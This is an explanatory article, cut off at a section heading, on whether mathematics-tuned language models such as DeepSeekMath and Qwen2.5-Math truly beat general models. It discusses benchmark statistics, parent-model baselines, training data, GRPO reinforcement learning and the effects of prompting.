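# Mathematics-specialised language models compared with general models on new benchmarks

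## Terms and tests needed to compare mathematics models

A language model is a program that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict which words come next. Some developers take such a model and train it further on mathematics. Two well-known results are DeepSeekMath, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2024, and Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba released later that year. On standard tests these models beat ordinary ones of the same size, often by a lot. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, report 64.2% for their model on a test of grade-school word problems, against 40.3% for Mistral 7B, an ordinary model with the same number of parameters. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and "7B" stands for seven billion of them.)

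Such a lead is harder to interpret. The extra training may have taught the model mathematics, or it may have included material very close to the test, and either could produce the same score. Researchers have written new tests to separate the two explanations.

### Kinds of model

A general model is trained on broad text and code, with no separate stage for mathematics. Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama models are general models. A specialised model has had one or more further stages of training, mainly on mathematics. Its parent is the model from which that further training started.

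The parent matters because it is the only fair baseline for the extra training. DeepSeekMath's parent is DeepSeek-Coder-Base-v1.5 7B, a model for writing programs. Setting DeepSeekMath beside Mistral 7B therefore measures the mathematical training and the earlier code training together. Qwen2.5-Math comes in three sizes (1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters), and the parent in each case is the general Qwen2.5 model of that size. But the table of base models that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, give has no row for those parents. It sets Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at 91.6% on the grade-school test, beside the older Qwen2-7B, at 79.9%. Some of that 11.7-point gap belongs to the newer parent, and the table can't show how much. For the previous generation it does hold the right pair: Qwen2-Math-7B scored 80.4% and its parent Qwen2-7B 79.9%, a gap of half a point. (On competition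 problems the same pair stood at 50.4% and 44.2%.)

Both general and specialised models can be either base models or instruction-tuned models. A base model has learned only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that its developers trained further to answer requests. DeepSeekMath comes in both forms, and a third version, DeepSeekMath-RL, had a further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good solutions of its own. On competition problems, the base model scored 36.2%, DeepSeekMath-Instruct 46.8% and DeepSeekMath-RL 51.7%. Comparing one developer's base model with another's instruction-tuned model can therefore produce a ten-point gap that has little to do with specialisation.

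Labels in the literature are looser than this. Yang and colleagues sort the models they compare with their own into "general" and "specific", and the "specific" group includes DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a programming model.

### GSM8K, MATH and MATH-500

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They paid people to write the problems and avoided ones that share a template or differ only in surface details. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Hugging Face, which hosts the data, lists 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain errors that break them.

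One of the problems runs roughly as follows. Mrs. Lim's cows gave 68 gallons of milk yesterday morning and 82 in the evening. This morning's milking came to 18 gallons less than yesterday morning's. She sold some in the afternoon, has 24 gallons left, and charges $3.50 a gallon. How much did she take in? A chain of thought is a written step-by-step solution that the model produces before its answer, and here it would go:

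1. This morning she got 68 − 18 = 50 gallons.
2. In all she got 68 + 82 + 50 = 200 gallons.
3. She sold 200 − 24 = 176 gallons.
4. She took in 176 × 3.50 = 616 dollars.

The marking program checks only the final answer, 616. A model that reaches the right number through bad reasoning gets full credit, and Cobbe and colleagues note that this happens. Writing out the steps still affects the score. When they trained a six-billion-parameter model to give the answer without intermediate steps, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

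MATH is harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. In one of the easier problems, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the model must find how many different pairs he can pick. The answer is 7, made up of one all-yellow pair and six pairs of different colours. The model writes its final answer in a marked box, and a program compares it with the reference answer after converting equivalent forms, such as 0.5 and 1/2, to the same form.

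As a rough human comparison, six university students tried 20 problems from the MATH test set, with an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. Language models at the time scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Their accuracy fell when they wrote out steps before answering, whereas on GSM8K it rose.

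MATH-500 is a subset of 500 problems from the MATH test set. Many recent reports give a MATH-500 score instead of a score on all 5,000 test problems. The two scores are not interchangeable, if only because a score on fewer problems is noisier.

A score on any of these tests also depends on the prompt, and the choice of prompt can change which model appears better. A zero-shot prompt contains just the problem, perhaps with an instruction to reason step by step. A few-shot prompt adds solved problems before it, commonly four to eight. Base models usually get few-shot prompts because they only continue text, and the examples show that a solution should come next and how the answer should look. Yang and colleagues gave their base models eight examples on GSM8K and four on MATH, and gave their instruction-tuned models none on either.

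Scores also depend on how many answers are sampled per problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, and reports usually lead with Pass@1. Some reports instead sample many answers and grade the most common one. Doing this with 64 samples raises DeepSeekMath's score on MATH from 51.7% to 60.9%.

### Telling a gap from noise

A test is a sample. With a different 1,319 word problems of the same kind, every model would score a little higher or lower. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, written at the AI company Anthropic, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool and works out how far a score would move from draw to draw. When every answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of the score is

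√( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share correct and n the number of problems. For a model that scores 80% on GSM8K this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,319), or 0.011, which is 1.1 percentage points. About 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% confidence interval, here from 77.8% to 82.2%.

| Test | Problems | Standard error at 80% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.6 points | ± 1.1 points |
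| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.1 points | ± 2.2 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.8 points | ± 3.5 points |

The difference between two models' scores is noisier than either score, because both vary by chance. If only the two total scores are available, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). For two models near 80% on GSM8K, that is about 1.6 points, so a difference of less than three points could easily be due to chance.

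Some well-known claims are close to the threshold of statistical significance. Yang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B beats the general Qwen2-72B, a model ten times its size, by 91.6% to 89.5% on GSM8K. The gap is 2.1 points, or about 28 problems. Its standard error, calculated from the total scores alone, is 1.14 points, so the 95% interval runs from just below zero to 4.3 points. On MATH, which has 5,000 problems, the same models scored 55.4% and 51.1%, and the standard error of the gap is only about 1.0 point. By this calculation, the lead on MATH is statistically significant and the lead on GSM8K narrowly misses significance.

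This reckoning is too cautious, though, because it ignores the fact that both models answered the same problems. Some of the luck in the draw is shared: if the 1,319 problems happen to be easy ones, both scores go up, and the gap between them barely moves. A paired comparison uses this. It takes the difference between the two models on each problem and computes the standard error of those differences. Miller gives the equivalent formula in terms of ρ, the correlation between the two models' results problem by problem:

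√( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B )

The same questions tend to be hard for unrelated models, so ρ is usually positive, which reduces the standard error without further testing. If ρ were 0.5 for the two Qwen models, the value in one of Miller's hypothetical examples, the standard error of the GSM8K gap would drop from 1.14 to 0.81 points, and the 95% interval would run from 0.5 to 3.7, excluding zero. Whether the gap is statistically significant therefore depends on problem-by-problem results, but developers mostly publish only totals.

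It helps to know in advance how small a gap a test can detect. Miller calculates that, with paired questions, moderately correlated models and no randomness in the answers, a test needs about 1,000 questions to detect a true three-point difference 80% of the time. GSM8K is large enough. Under the same rather generous assumptions, MATH-500 can reliably detect only gaps of about four points or more.

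The simple formula also assumes that the problems are independent, which fails for tests that contain many versions of the same question. On a set of grade-school problems translated into several languages, Miller found that the correct standard error was nearly twice the one the formula gives. A test with fifty variants of each of a hundred problems has an effective sample size much closer to a hundred than to five thousand.

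These calculations don't account for errors that push a score in one direction, such as a prompt that suits one model or test problems that leaked into its training data (contamination). Adding more questions makes the score more precise but doesn't remove these errors.

### Tests that the best models have used up

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated from the models available and estimated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% on the MATH benchmark. Three years later, DeepSeekMath scored above 50% with seven billion parameters.

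*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) follows 39 models across 14 benchmarks up to December 2025. It counts a benchmark as saturated once the best scores pass 90%, because scores then vary too little to rank the leading models.

GSM8K passed that threshold early. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) dates this to Gemini 1.5 Pro, about three years after the test appeared, but that is too late, since Shao and colleagues list the earlier GPT-4 at 92.0%. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), a survey of 158 benchmarks, classes GSM8K as a "saturated legacy benchmark" that no longer separates the leading models. By December 2024, OpenAI's o1 had an almost perfect score on MATH. MATH-500 is also saturated, with a top score of 99.4%, for GPT-5, on Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* page.

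Differences between scores near the top of GSM8K mean very little. The gap between 97% and 98% is 13 problems, and if the GSM8K paper's estimate is about right, up to 26 problems in the test set may be faulty.

Developers no longer always report scores on these tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 were released without a MATH-500 score, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), though developers can also drop a test because of cost or positioning. The 2024 scores of DeepSeekMath and Qwen2.5-Math are therefore out of date as a ranking of what AI can do. They are still useful for studying the effect of mathematical training, because small models of that generation scored far enough below the ceiling for the effect to show.

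### Four kinds of transfer

Transfer means that a gain on one test or task carries over to another. A specialised model's lead on GSM8K might carry over to similar tests or tasks, but that would be weak evidence that it carries over to very different ones.

The test closest to an existing benchmark uses new problems of the same type. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from language models to match GSM8K in number of steps and size of answer. When annotators were shown four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, where guessing gives 20%. If a model does clearly worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, harder problems are therefore an unlikely explanation.

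Transfer to problems with altered numbers or wording tests whether a model can apply a method when the original problem may well have been in its training data. Yang and colleagues found such pairs already in MATH. One training problem asks for the remainder when 1 + 2 + … + 10 is divided by 8, and a test problem replaces the 8 with 9. The sum is 55, so the answers are 7 and 1, and a model must apply the method rather than repeat the memorised answer to get the test problem right. Yang and colleagues removed such near-duplicates from their training data. Passing a test of this kind shows only limited transfer because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, changing the numbers explores only a tiny part of the space of possible problems.

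Models can also be tested on formal proofs. Shao and colleagues gave their base model olympiad-level statements with informal proofs and had it write formal proofs for Isabelle, a program that checks every step. Remembering a final number doesn't help with this task. But the model must also be fluent in Isabelle's language, so it can fail because of syntax rather than mathematics.

Transfer to reasoning outside mathematics is the furthest kind. The usual tests are MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that mostly need several steps of reasoning. MMLU includes some mathematics and science, so a gain on the whole exam has to be broken down by subject before it counts as transfer of this kind. The choice of baseline matters most here. On MMLU, DeepSeekMath-Base scores above its parent model but below Mistral 7B.

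## How a general model is tuned for mathematics, and what it gains

How a specialised model gained its lead affects whether that lead carries over to new tests. DeepSeekMath and Qwen2.5-Math both went through three stages of further training. In continued pretraining, the model still learns to predict text, but most of the text is now mathematics. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate written solutions to example problems. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions, and training makes the better ones more likely.

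Shao and colleagues give DeepSeekMath's scores after each stage, and also those of the code model it started from:

| Version of the model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Parent (DeepSeek-Coder-Base-v1.5 7B) | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| After continued pretraining | 64.2% | 36.2% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.9% | 46.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 88.2% | 51.7% |

Continued pretraining produced about 60% of the total gain on both tests. It was also by far the largest stage, using 500 billion tokens (words and fragments of words), compared with 776,000 worked examples in fine-tuning and about 144,000 questions in reinforcement learning.

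### Collecting the mathematical text

Most web pages contain no mathematics, so a developer first has to find the ones that do. Shao and colleagues started from OpenWebMath, an existing collection of mathematical web pages totalling 13.6 billion tokens, and used it to teach a classifier what such pages look like. The classifier was fastText, a small program that judges a page by its words and by runs of up to three words. It is cheap enough to run over billions of pages. They then worked in rounds:

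1. They trained the classifier on 500,000 documents from OpenWebMath as positive examples and 500,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, as negative ones.
2. They ran it over the 40 billion pages that remained in Common Crawl after they removed duplicates, ranked the pages by score and kept the top of the list. To decide how much to keep, they pretrained trial models on the top 40, 80, 120 and 160 billion tokens. In the first round they kept 40 billion.
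3. They looked for websites that the classifier had only partly covered. Wherever it had picked more than 10% of a site's pages, as it might for the question-and-answer site MathOverflow, they marked by hand which addresses on the site held mathematics. The pages it had missed at those addresses became new positive examples.
4. They trained a better classifier on the larger set of examples and started again.

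Without the third step the process would stall, because a classifier trained only on OpenWebMath mostly finds pages that resemble it. After four rounds Shao and colleagues had 35.5 million pages, totalling 120 billion tokens. They stopped there because the third round had already collected nearly 98% of the fourth round's data. They also removed text that overlapped with GSM8K, MATH and several Chinese tests.

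DeepSeekMath was trained on 500 billion tokens, 56% of them from this corpus, so training covered the corpus a little more than twice. Another 20% was code from GitHub, 10% was scientific papers from arXiv, 4% was mathematical code, and 10% was ordinary web text in English and Chinese.

Yang and colleagues began in much the same way for the Qwen models, with a fastText classifier and repeated searches of the web. A small language model, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, then graded the documents for quality. A large one, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, extracted and cleaned up question-and-answer pairs from the collected pages and wrote new pairs. Qwen2-Math was trained on the resulting 700 billion tokens. For Qwen2.5-Math, Yang and colleagues expanded the corpus to over a trillion tokens with text written by Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, the strongest model of the previous generation, and with more web pages, books and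 code, especially in Chinese.

*Advancing Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) traces open work on continued pretraining for mathematics back to Llemma, a 2023 model whose developers relied on open-source collections. It credits DeepSeekMath with better selection of web pages and the Qwen models with the turn to synthetic data. When *MegaMath* (2025) appeared, its 371 billion tokens of web, code and synthetic text made up the largest open mathematics corpus, about half the size of Qwen's first corpus.

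### Which text helps

Shao and colleagues tested how much the choice of training text matters. They trained a separate copy of one small general model, with 1.3 billion parameters, on each of four mathematical corpora for 150 billion tokens, and kept the other settings the same.

| Corpus | Size (billion tokens) | Approximate passes through it | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematics training | – | – | 2.9% | 3.0% |
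| MathPile | 8.9 | 17 | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| OpenWebMath | 13.6 | 11 | 11.5% | 8.9% |
| Proof-Pile-2 | 51.9 | 3 | 14.3% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeekMath Corpus | 120.2 | 1.2 | 23.8% | 13.6% |

Training a model on 150 billion tokens of mathematics does not necessarily make it better at grade-school word problems. The scores of a model trained on MathPile and one with no mathematical training differed by only about three problems out of 1,319. "Trained on mathematics" is therefore a poor description of a model unless the training data is also specified.

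The test mixes up the size of a corpus with its quality, though. Every corpus got the same amount of training, so the model read the small ones many times over, and its scores on them soon stopped improving. Part of DeepSeek's lead is therefore due to size alone. Shao and colleagues partly address this. After 50 billion tokens, when the model had read Proof-Pile-2 only once, the copy trained on DeepSeek's corpus was already ahead, which suggests that DeepSeek's text is also better. They offer no such check for MathPile, the smallest of the four corpora.

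*MathPile* (2023) reports better results from training Mistral 7B, a larger and stronger model, on parts of the corpus for three passes. Most parts raised scores on most tests, but the arXiv part raised GSM8K only slightly and lowered MATH, and arXiv papers make up more than 85% of the corpus. Shao and colleagues trained their 7B code model on 40 billion tokens of arXiv text. Its GSM8K score fell from 29.0% to 23.6% with MathPile and to 28.1% with a fuller collection of arXiv papers, and MATH dropped by about a point in both cases. The two groups got different results from MathPile as a whole, but both sets of results suggest that arXiv papers help little or not at all on these tests.

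Research papers probably prepare a model poorly for this kind of test because their writers skip routine steps, which make up most of a GSM8K solution. Shao and colleagues are cautious about the result, since they didn't test arXiv text in combination with other data or on larger models. They still used it for a tenth of DeepSeekMath's training.

*MathPile* also reports that continued pretraining directly on some synthetic datasets made Mistral 7B worse, whereas Yang and colleagues got good results from their synthetic text. The difference may be due to the strength of the model that wrote the text, or to the collected pages that Qwen's models used as reference material, but no one has run the two recipes side by side.

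The order of training may matter too. DeepSeek chose a code model as the starting point because of another trial with the 1.3B model. One copy was trained on 400 billion tokens of code and then 150 billion of mathematics. A control copy was trained on 400 billion tokens of general text and then the same mathematics. The code-first copy scored 21.9% on GSM8K against the control's 19.1%, and 15.3% on MATH against 14.4%. Calculated from the totals alone, neither gap is significant at the 95% level, although both favour the code-first copy. During the mathematical stage, however, the code-first copy's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 25.0% to 12.2%. Mixing code into that stage prevented most of the loss, and DeepSeekMath's mix includes code.

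Training a small model only on mathematics differs from normal practice, where mathematics is one part of the training data. The later *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) instead continues the ordinary training of a partly trained 8B model, with mathematics making up 30% of the data, and changes only that 30% between runs. Runs use 100 billion tokens for small corpora and 300 billion for large ones, which also tests whether a larger corpus can make up for lower quality.

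### Supervised fine-tuning

Shao and colleagues drew their fine-tuning examples from English and Chinese sources, including Chinese school problems on 76 topics. Some solutions are a chain of thought in words, some are computer programs, and some alternate between reasoning and calls to a Python interpreter. Fine-tuning took only 500 training steps.

Yang and colleagues let their models write most of the solutions. They started with 580,000 English and 500,000 Chinese problems, some taken from existing training sets, including those of GSM8K and MATH, and others made by altering those problems. The best model available at the time then wrote many solutions to each problem. When they knew the right answer, they kept only solutions that reached it. For the remaining problems, including the altered ones, they guessed the answer by a weighted majority vote among the solutions, then kept the solutions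 that a reward model scored highest. A reward model is a second language model that outputs a score instead of text. They trained theirs on sets of six solutions to a problem, so that it would score solutions with right final answers above the others. They fine-tuned on the solutions they had kept, used the improved model to write better ones, and repeated the process. The final set has 2 million English solutions and 500,000 Chinese ones, plus a separate set in which the model uses Python.

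The score after this stage depends on the base model and on the examples, and developers usually change both at once. In *MathFusion*, Pei, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeekMath's base model and two general ones, Llama3-8B and Mistral 7B, on the same examples. They made new training problems by joining old ones. In one, a boat makes 4 trips a day for 2 days with up to 12 people on each trip. The number of people it can carry (96) becomes the number on the first of four buses in a second problem, and the model must find how many people travel by bus altogether. Their table also includes results from earlier work with a much larger set, DART-Math.

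| Test and fine-tuning examples | DeepSeekMath base | Llama3-8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 15,000 original training problems | 30.6% | 17.5% | 12.4% |
| MATH, 60,000 from MathFusion | 53.4% | 46.5% | 41.6% |
| MATH, 590,000 from DART-Math | 53.6% | 46.6% | 45.5% |
| GSM8K, 15,000 original training problems | 66.3% | 65.4% | 60.3% |
| GSM8K, 60,000 from MathFusion | 77.9% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
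| GSM8K, 590,000 from DART-Math | 86.8% | 81.1% | 81.1% |

On MATH, the specialised DeepSeekMath base stays ahead whichever fine-tuning examples are used, but its lead over Mistral 7B shrinks from 18 points to 12 and then to 8 as the fine-tuning improves. Good fine-tuning therefore makes up for much of the missing mathematical pretraining. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school problems, the ranking depends on the examples. The two general models match or slightly beat the specialised one with MathFusion's set, but trail it by almost six points with DART-Math's. Four further tests, which included college and olympiad mathematics, supplied none of the training problems. With the MathFusion examples, the DeepSeekMath base led the better general model by 4.6 to 22.4 points on all four.

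After fine-tuning on the smallest set, the 15,000 original problems, DeepSeekMath scored 30.6% on MATH, lower than the 36.2% that Shao and colleagues report for it without fine-tuning. The two groups used different prompts, so the drop may not be real, but fine-tuning evidently does not guarantee a gain.

### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

In the last stage, both developers used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced with DeepSeekMath. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, each solution is scored, and training raises the probability of those that scored above the group's average.

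GRPO is a cheaper version of an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). In PPO, a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, estimates how much reward to expect at each point in a solution, and the training signal is how far the actual reward beats that estimate. Storing and training the second network takes a great deal of memory. It is also hard to train well, because the reward normally comes only at the end of the solution. GRPO replaces the estimate with the group's average. If a problem has G solutions with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of solution i is

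Âᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r) ) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose the model writes four solutions and a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0. On a hard problem with one right solution, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right solution has an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58 each. On an easy problem with three right solutions, each right one has +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. A right answer therefore counts three times as much where it is rare. If all four are right, or all four wrong, there is no difference to learn from.

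For that reason, Yang and colleagues used fine-tuned models to answer each candidate question eight times and kept only the questions answered correctly two to five times. This left 66,000 questions, and the model then wrote 32 solutions to each.

Their reward also has more shades than right or wrong. If s is the reward model's score and v is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

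r = σ(0.5 · s) + (v − 1)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Right answers thus earn between 0 and 1, and wrong ones between −1 and 0. No wrong answer can overtake a right one, but the reward model still ranks solutions within each kind. With four made-up solutions:

| Solution | Final answer | Reward model's score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 2 | 0.73 | +1.26 |
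| B | right | −1 | 0.38 | +0.65 |
| C | wrong | 1 | −0.38 | −0.65 |
| D | wrong | −2 | −0.73 | −1.26 |

Solution B might reach the right number through doubtful reasoning. Training still makes the model more likely to produce B, but the increase is smaller than for A.

The advantages then go into the quantity that training maximises, averaged over problems:

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ [ min( ρᵢₜ Âᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âᵢ ) − β · KLᵢₜ ]

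Here |oᵢ| is the length of solution i in tokens, and ρᵢₜ is the probability the model now gives to token t of that solution, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the solution. If a token in solution A had probability 0.50 and now has 0.55, ρ is 1.1 and the token contributes 1.1 × 1.26. The clip function limits how much a single round of solutions can change the model. If ε is 0.2, raising this token's probability beyond 0.60 brings no further benefit, because ρ counts for at most 1.2. For a wrong solution, lowering a token's probability below 80% of its old value brings no further benefit. The last term, KL, measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets how heavily this drift is penalised. Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04, while Yang and colleagues set it to 0.001, a much weaker penalty.

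Shao and colleagues trained their model on questions related to GSM8K and MATH, sampling 64 solutions per question and scoring them with a learned reward model. Scores rose on both tests. They also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese school test with no questions in this stage of training. The researchers found that GRPO did better on GSM8K and MATH than a simpler method that reinforces all correct solutions equally and doesn't penalise wrong ones.

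For judging a specialised model, the most useful finding of Shao and colleagues is that reinforcement learning raised the majority-vote score, where the most common answer has to be right, but did not raise Pass@k, where one right answer in k tries is enough. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 30 times in 100 but gives one particular wrong answer 40 times, and after reinforcement learning it answers correctly 70 times. Its single-try score rises from 30% to 70% and its majority vote becomes correct, but with 64 tries it would almost certainly have found the right answer before as well. Shao and colleagues conclude that this stage made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, and did not improve its underlying ability. They suspect this is because they reused questions from the fine-tuning stage and sampled solutions in a simple way, so the finding may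 not hold for reinforcement learning in general.

### Gains by model size

The published results for Qwen2 and Qwen2-Math most clearly isolate the effect of continued pretraining. Yang and colleagues tested both models at three sizes with the same prompts and reported the results in one table.

| Size | Test | Qwen2 | Qwen2-Math | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 58.5% | 71.3% | +12.8 |
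| 1.5B | MATH | 21.7% | 44.4% | +22.7 |
| 1.5B | MMLU-STEM | 44.8% | 50.4% | +5.6 |
| 7B | GSM8K | 79.9% | 80.4% | +0.5 |
| 7B | MATH | 44.2% | 50.4% | +6.2 |
| 7B | MMLU-STEM | 67.6% | 65.7% | −1.9 |
| 72B | GSM8K | 89.5% | 89.1% | −0.4 |
| 72B | MATH | 51.1% | 60.5% | +9.4 |
| 72B | MMLU-STEM | 79.9% | 79.1% | −0.8 |

MMLU-STEM is the science and mathematics part of the MMLU exam. The smallest model gained the most on every test. On GSM8K, the two larger models showed no gain distinguishable from chance after training on 700 billion tokens of mathematics. They had less room to improve, and had presumably already learned grade-school arithmetic from their general training. Competition mathematics is rarer in general text, and the extra training helped models of every size with it. Gains didn't always shrink as model size increased, since the 72B model gained more on MATH than the 7B model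 did.

On the competition problems in MATH, mathematical training raised scores about as much as using a general model five to ten times larger. Qwen2-Math-1.5B scored 44.4%, matching the general Qwen2-7B at 44.2%, and Qwen2-Math-7B scored 50.4%, nearly matching Qwen2-72B at 51.1%. The training helped much less on GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, and the small drops on MMLU-STEM suggest that models may lose a little scientific knowledge during mathematical training.

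The finished models show the same unevenness. Averaged over seven English tests, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct scored 56.9%, the same as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a general model more than forty times its size. The smaller model scored higher on MATH (75.8% against 65.7%) but lower on MMLU-STEM (57.5% against 80.4%), so the average depends heavily on how many competition-style tests it includes. The largest model in the series, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, averaged 68.2%, against 62.0% for GPT-4o, then one of the leading general models.

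### Comparing with the right parent

Yang and colleagues compare Qwen2.5-Math with the general model Qwen2, not with the newer general model it was built from. The 15.7 points by which Qwen2.5-Math-72B beats Qwen2-72B on MATH therefore include the newer general model's improvement over Qwen2 as well as any gain from tuning for mathematics.

Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published the missing base scores for the general Qwen2.5 models when it released them. Comparing these with the Qwen2.5-Math scores gives the like-for-like gain.

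| Size | Test | Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-Math | Gain over Qwen2.5 | Gain over Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 68.5% | 76.8% | +8.3 | +18.3 |
| 1.5B | MATH | 35.0% | 49.8% | +14.8 | +28.1 |
| 7B | GSM8K | 85.4% | 91.6% | +6.2 | +11.7 |
| 7B | MATH | 49.8% | 55.4% | +5.6 | +11.2 |
| 72B | GSM8K | 91.5% | 90.8% | −0.7 | +1.3 |
| 72B | MATH | 62.1% | 66.8% | +4.7 | +15.7 |

Comparing each specialised model with the general model it was tuned from halves the measured gain on MATH at 1.5B and 7B and cuts it by 70% at 72B, but some gain remains at every size. On MMLU-STEM, the specialised models score 3.5 points lower than those general models at 1.5B, 4.5 points lower at 7B, and the same at 72B.

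The gains and losses in the table are approximate because they come from subtracting scores across two publications. The Qwen2 models appear in both, so their scores can be compared. On MATH, the two sets of Qwen2 scores agree to within 0.7 points at every size, so the MATH gains are probably sound. On GSM8K, they agree at 7B and 72B, but Qwen2-1.5B scores 46.9% in one publication and 58.5% in the other, perhaps partly because one test used four solved examples in the prompt and the other used eight. This discrepancy is larger than the 8.3-point GSM8K gain at 1.5B, so that gain could be an artefact. The MMLU-STEM losses are, if anything, understated, because Qwen2 scored up to 3.4 points higher in the publication that has the Qwen2.5-Math scores.

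The instruction-tuned models are easier to compare. The GSM8K and MATH scores for Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-72B-Instruct are the same in both publications, which is a good sign that the two tests ran under similar conditions.

| Size | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Instruct | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | MATH, Qwen2.5-Instruct | MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 73.2% | 84.8% | 55.2% | 75.8% |
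| 7B | 91.6% | 95.2% | 75.5% | 83.6% |
| 72B | 95.8% | 95.9% | 83.1% | 85.9% |

Few people use a base model directly, so this is the relevant table for choosing between these models. At 1.5B the specialised version is far better at both kinds of problem. At 72B the gap is one problem on GSM8K and 2.8 points on MATH.

The gains were smaller partly because the general Qwen2.5 model already used some of the specialised methods, which left less for a separate mathematical stage to add. Qwen credits the improvement in Qwen2.5's mathematics to methods taken from Qwen2-Math. On MATH, the gain from continued pretraining fell between the two generations from 22.7 to 14.8 points at 1.5B, from 6.2 to 5.6 at 7B and from 9.4 to 4.7 at 72B, even though the second corpus was larger.

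For DeepSeekMath, using the wrong baseline understates the gain from specialisation instead of overstating it. The model beats Mistral 7B by 23.9 points on GSM8K, but it beats its actual parent, which was weaker than Mistral 7B, by 35.2 points. On MATH the margins are 21.9 and 23.7 points.

The parent model had also already been trained on mathematical text. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) reports that DeepSeek made it by training a general model, DeepSeek-LLM 7B, on a further 2 trillion tokens, of which 70% was source code and 7% (140 billion tokens) was text related to mathematics. That is more mathematical text than the whole corpus DeepSeek later collected for DeepSeekMath. The parent scored 29.0% on GSM8K after this training, and the later rise to 64.2% is further evidence that the selection of text matters more than its volume.

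Some of the jump may also reflect a change in how the model works out answers. Code models do better when they can write and run a program. The parent scored 24.7% on MATH this way, about twice its 12.5% in words, and DeepSeekMath's base model scored 31.4% with Python. The gain from mathematical training is therefore 6.7 points with Python, compared with 23.7 in words, although the two tests used somewhat different prompts. The 1.3B trial fits this reading. When Shao and colleagues gave the code-first copy its mathematical training, its MATH score rose from 3.6% to 15.3% in words but slipped from 10.0% to 9.4% with Python. The copy also lost some of its programming ability during that training, which makes the comparison less clear. Still, a good share of what a code model gains from mathematical text seems to be the ability to do in words what it could already do in code.

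Even the correct parent is only approximately the starting point for the mathematical training. DeepSeek started from a copy saved just before the last phase of the parent's own training, when the updates get smaller and scores usually improve. That copy scored 42.9% on the MMLU exam, and the finished parent scored 49.1%. Yang and colleagues likewise started Qwen2-Math from intermediate copies of the Qwen2 models. The finished parent is the right comparison for someone choosing a model, because they could actually use it, but neither copy is ideal for studying what mathematical text does to a model.

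An experiment outside the two companies avoids most of these problems, because the same researchers tested a model before and after continued pretraining on mathematics. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), an existing training recipe raised Llama 3.2 3B from 28.2% to 38.4% on GSM8K and from 6.9% to 14.4% on MATH. The average gain across these two tests and a third, MathQA, was 6.3 points. The researchers then changed only the training method, using smaller batches and repeated passes over the data, and the average rose by another 5.2 points.

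## How zero-shot and few-shot prompting change the comparison

Most of the base-model scores above came from few-shot prompts, and most of the instruction-tuned scores came from zero-shot ones. Two published scores can therefore differ because of the prompt alone. One model scores 91.6% on GSM8K in one paper and 57.9% in another. That gap is nearly as large as the gain DeepSeekMath got from 500 billion tokens of continued pretraining.

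### What worked examples give a base model

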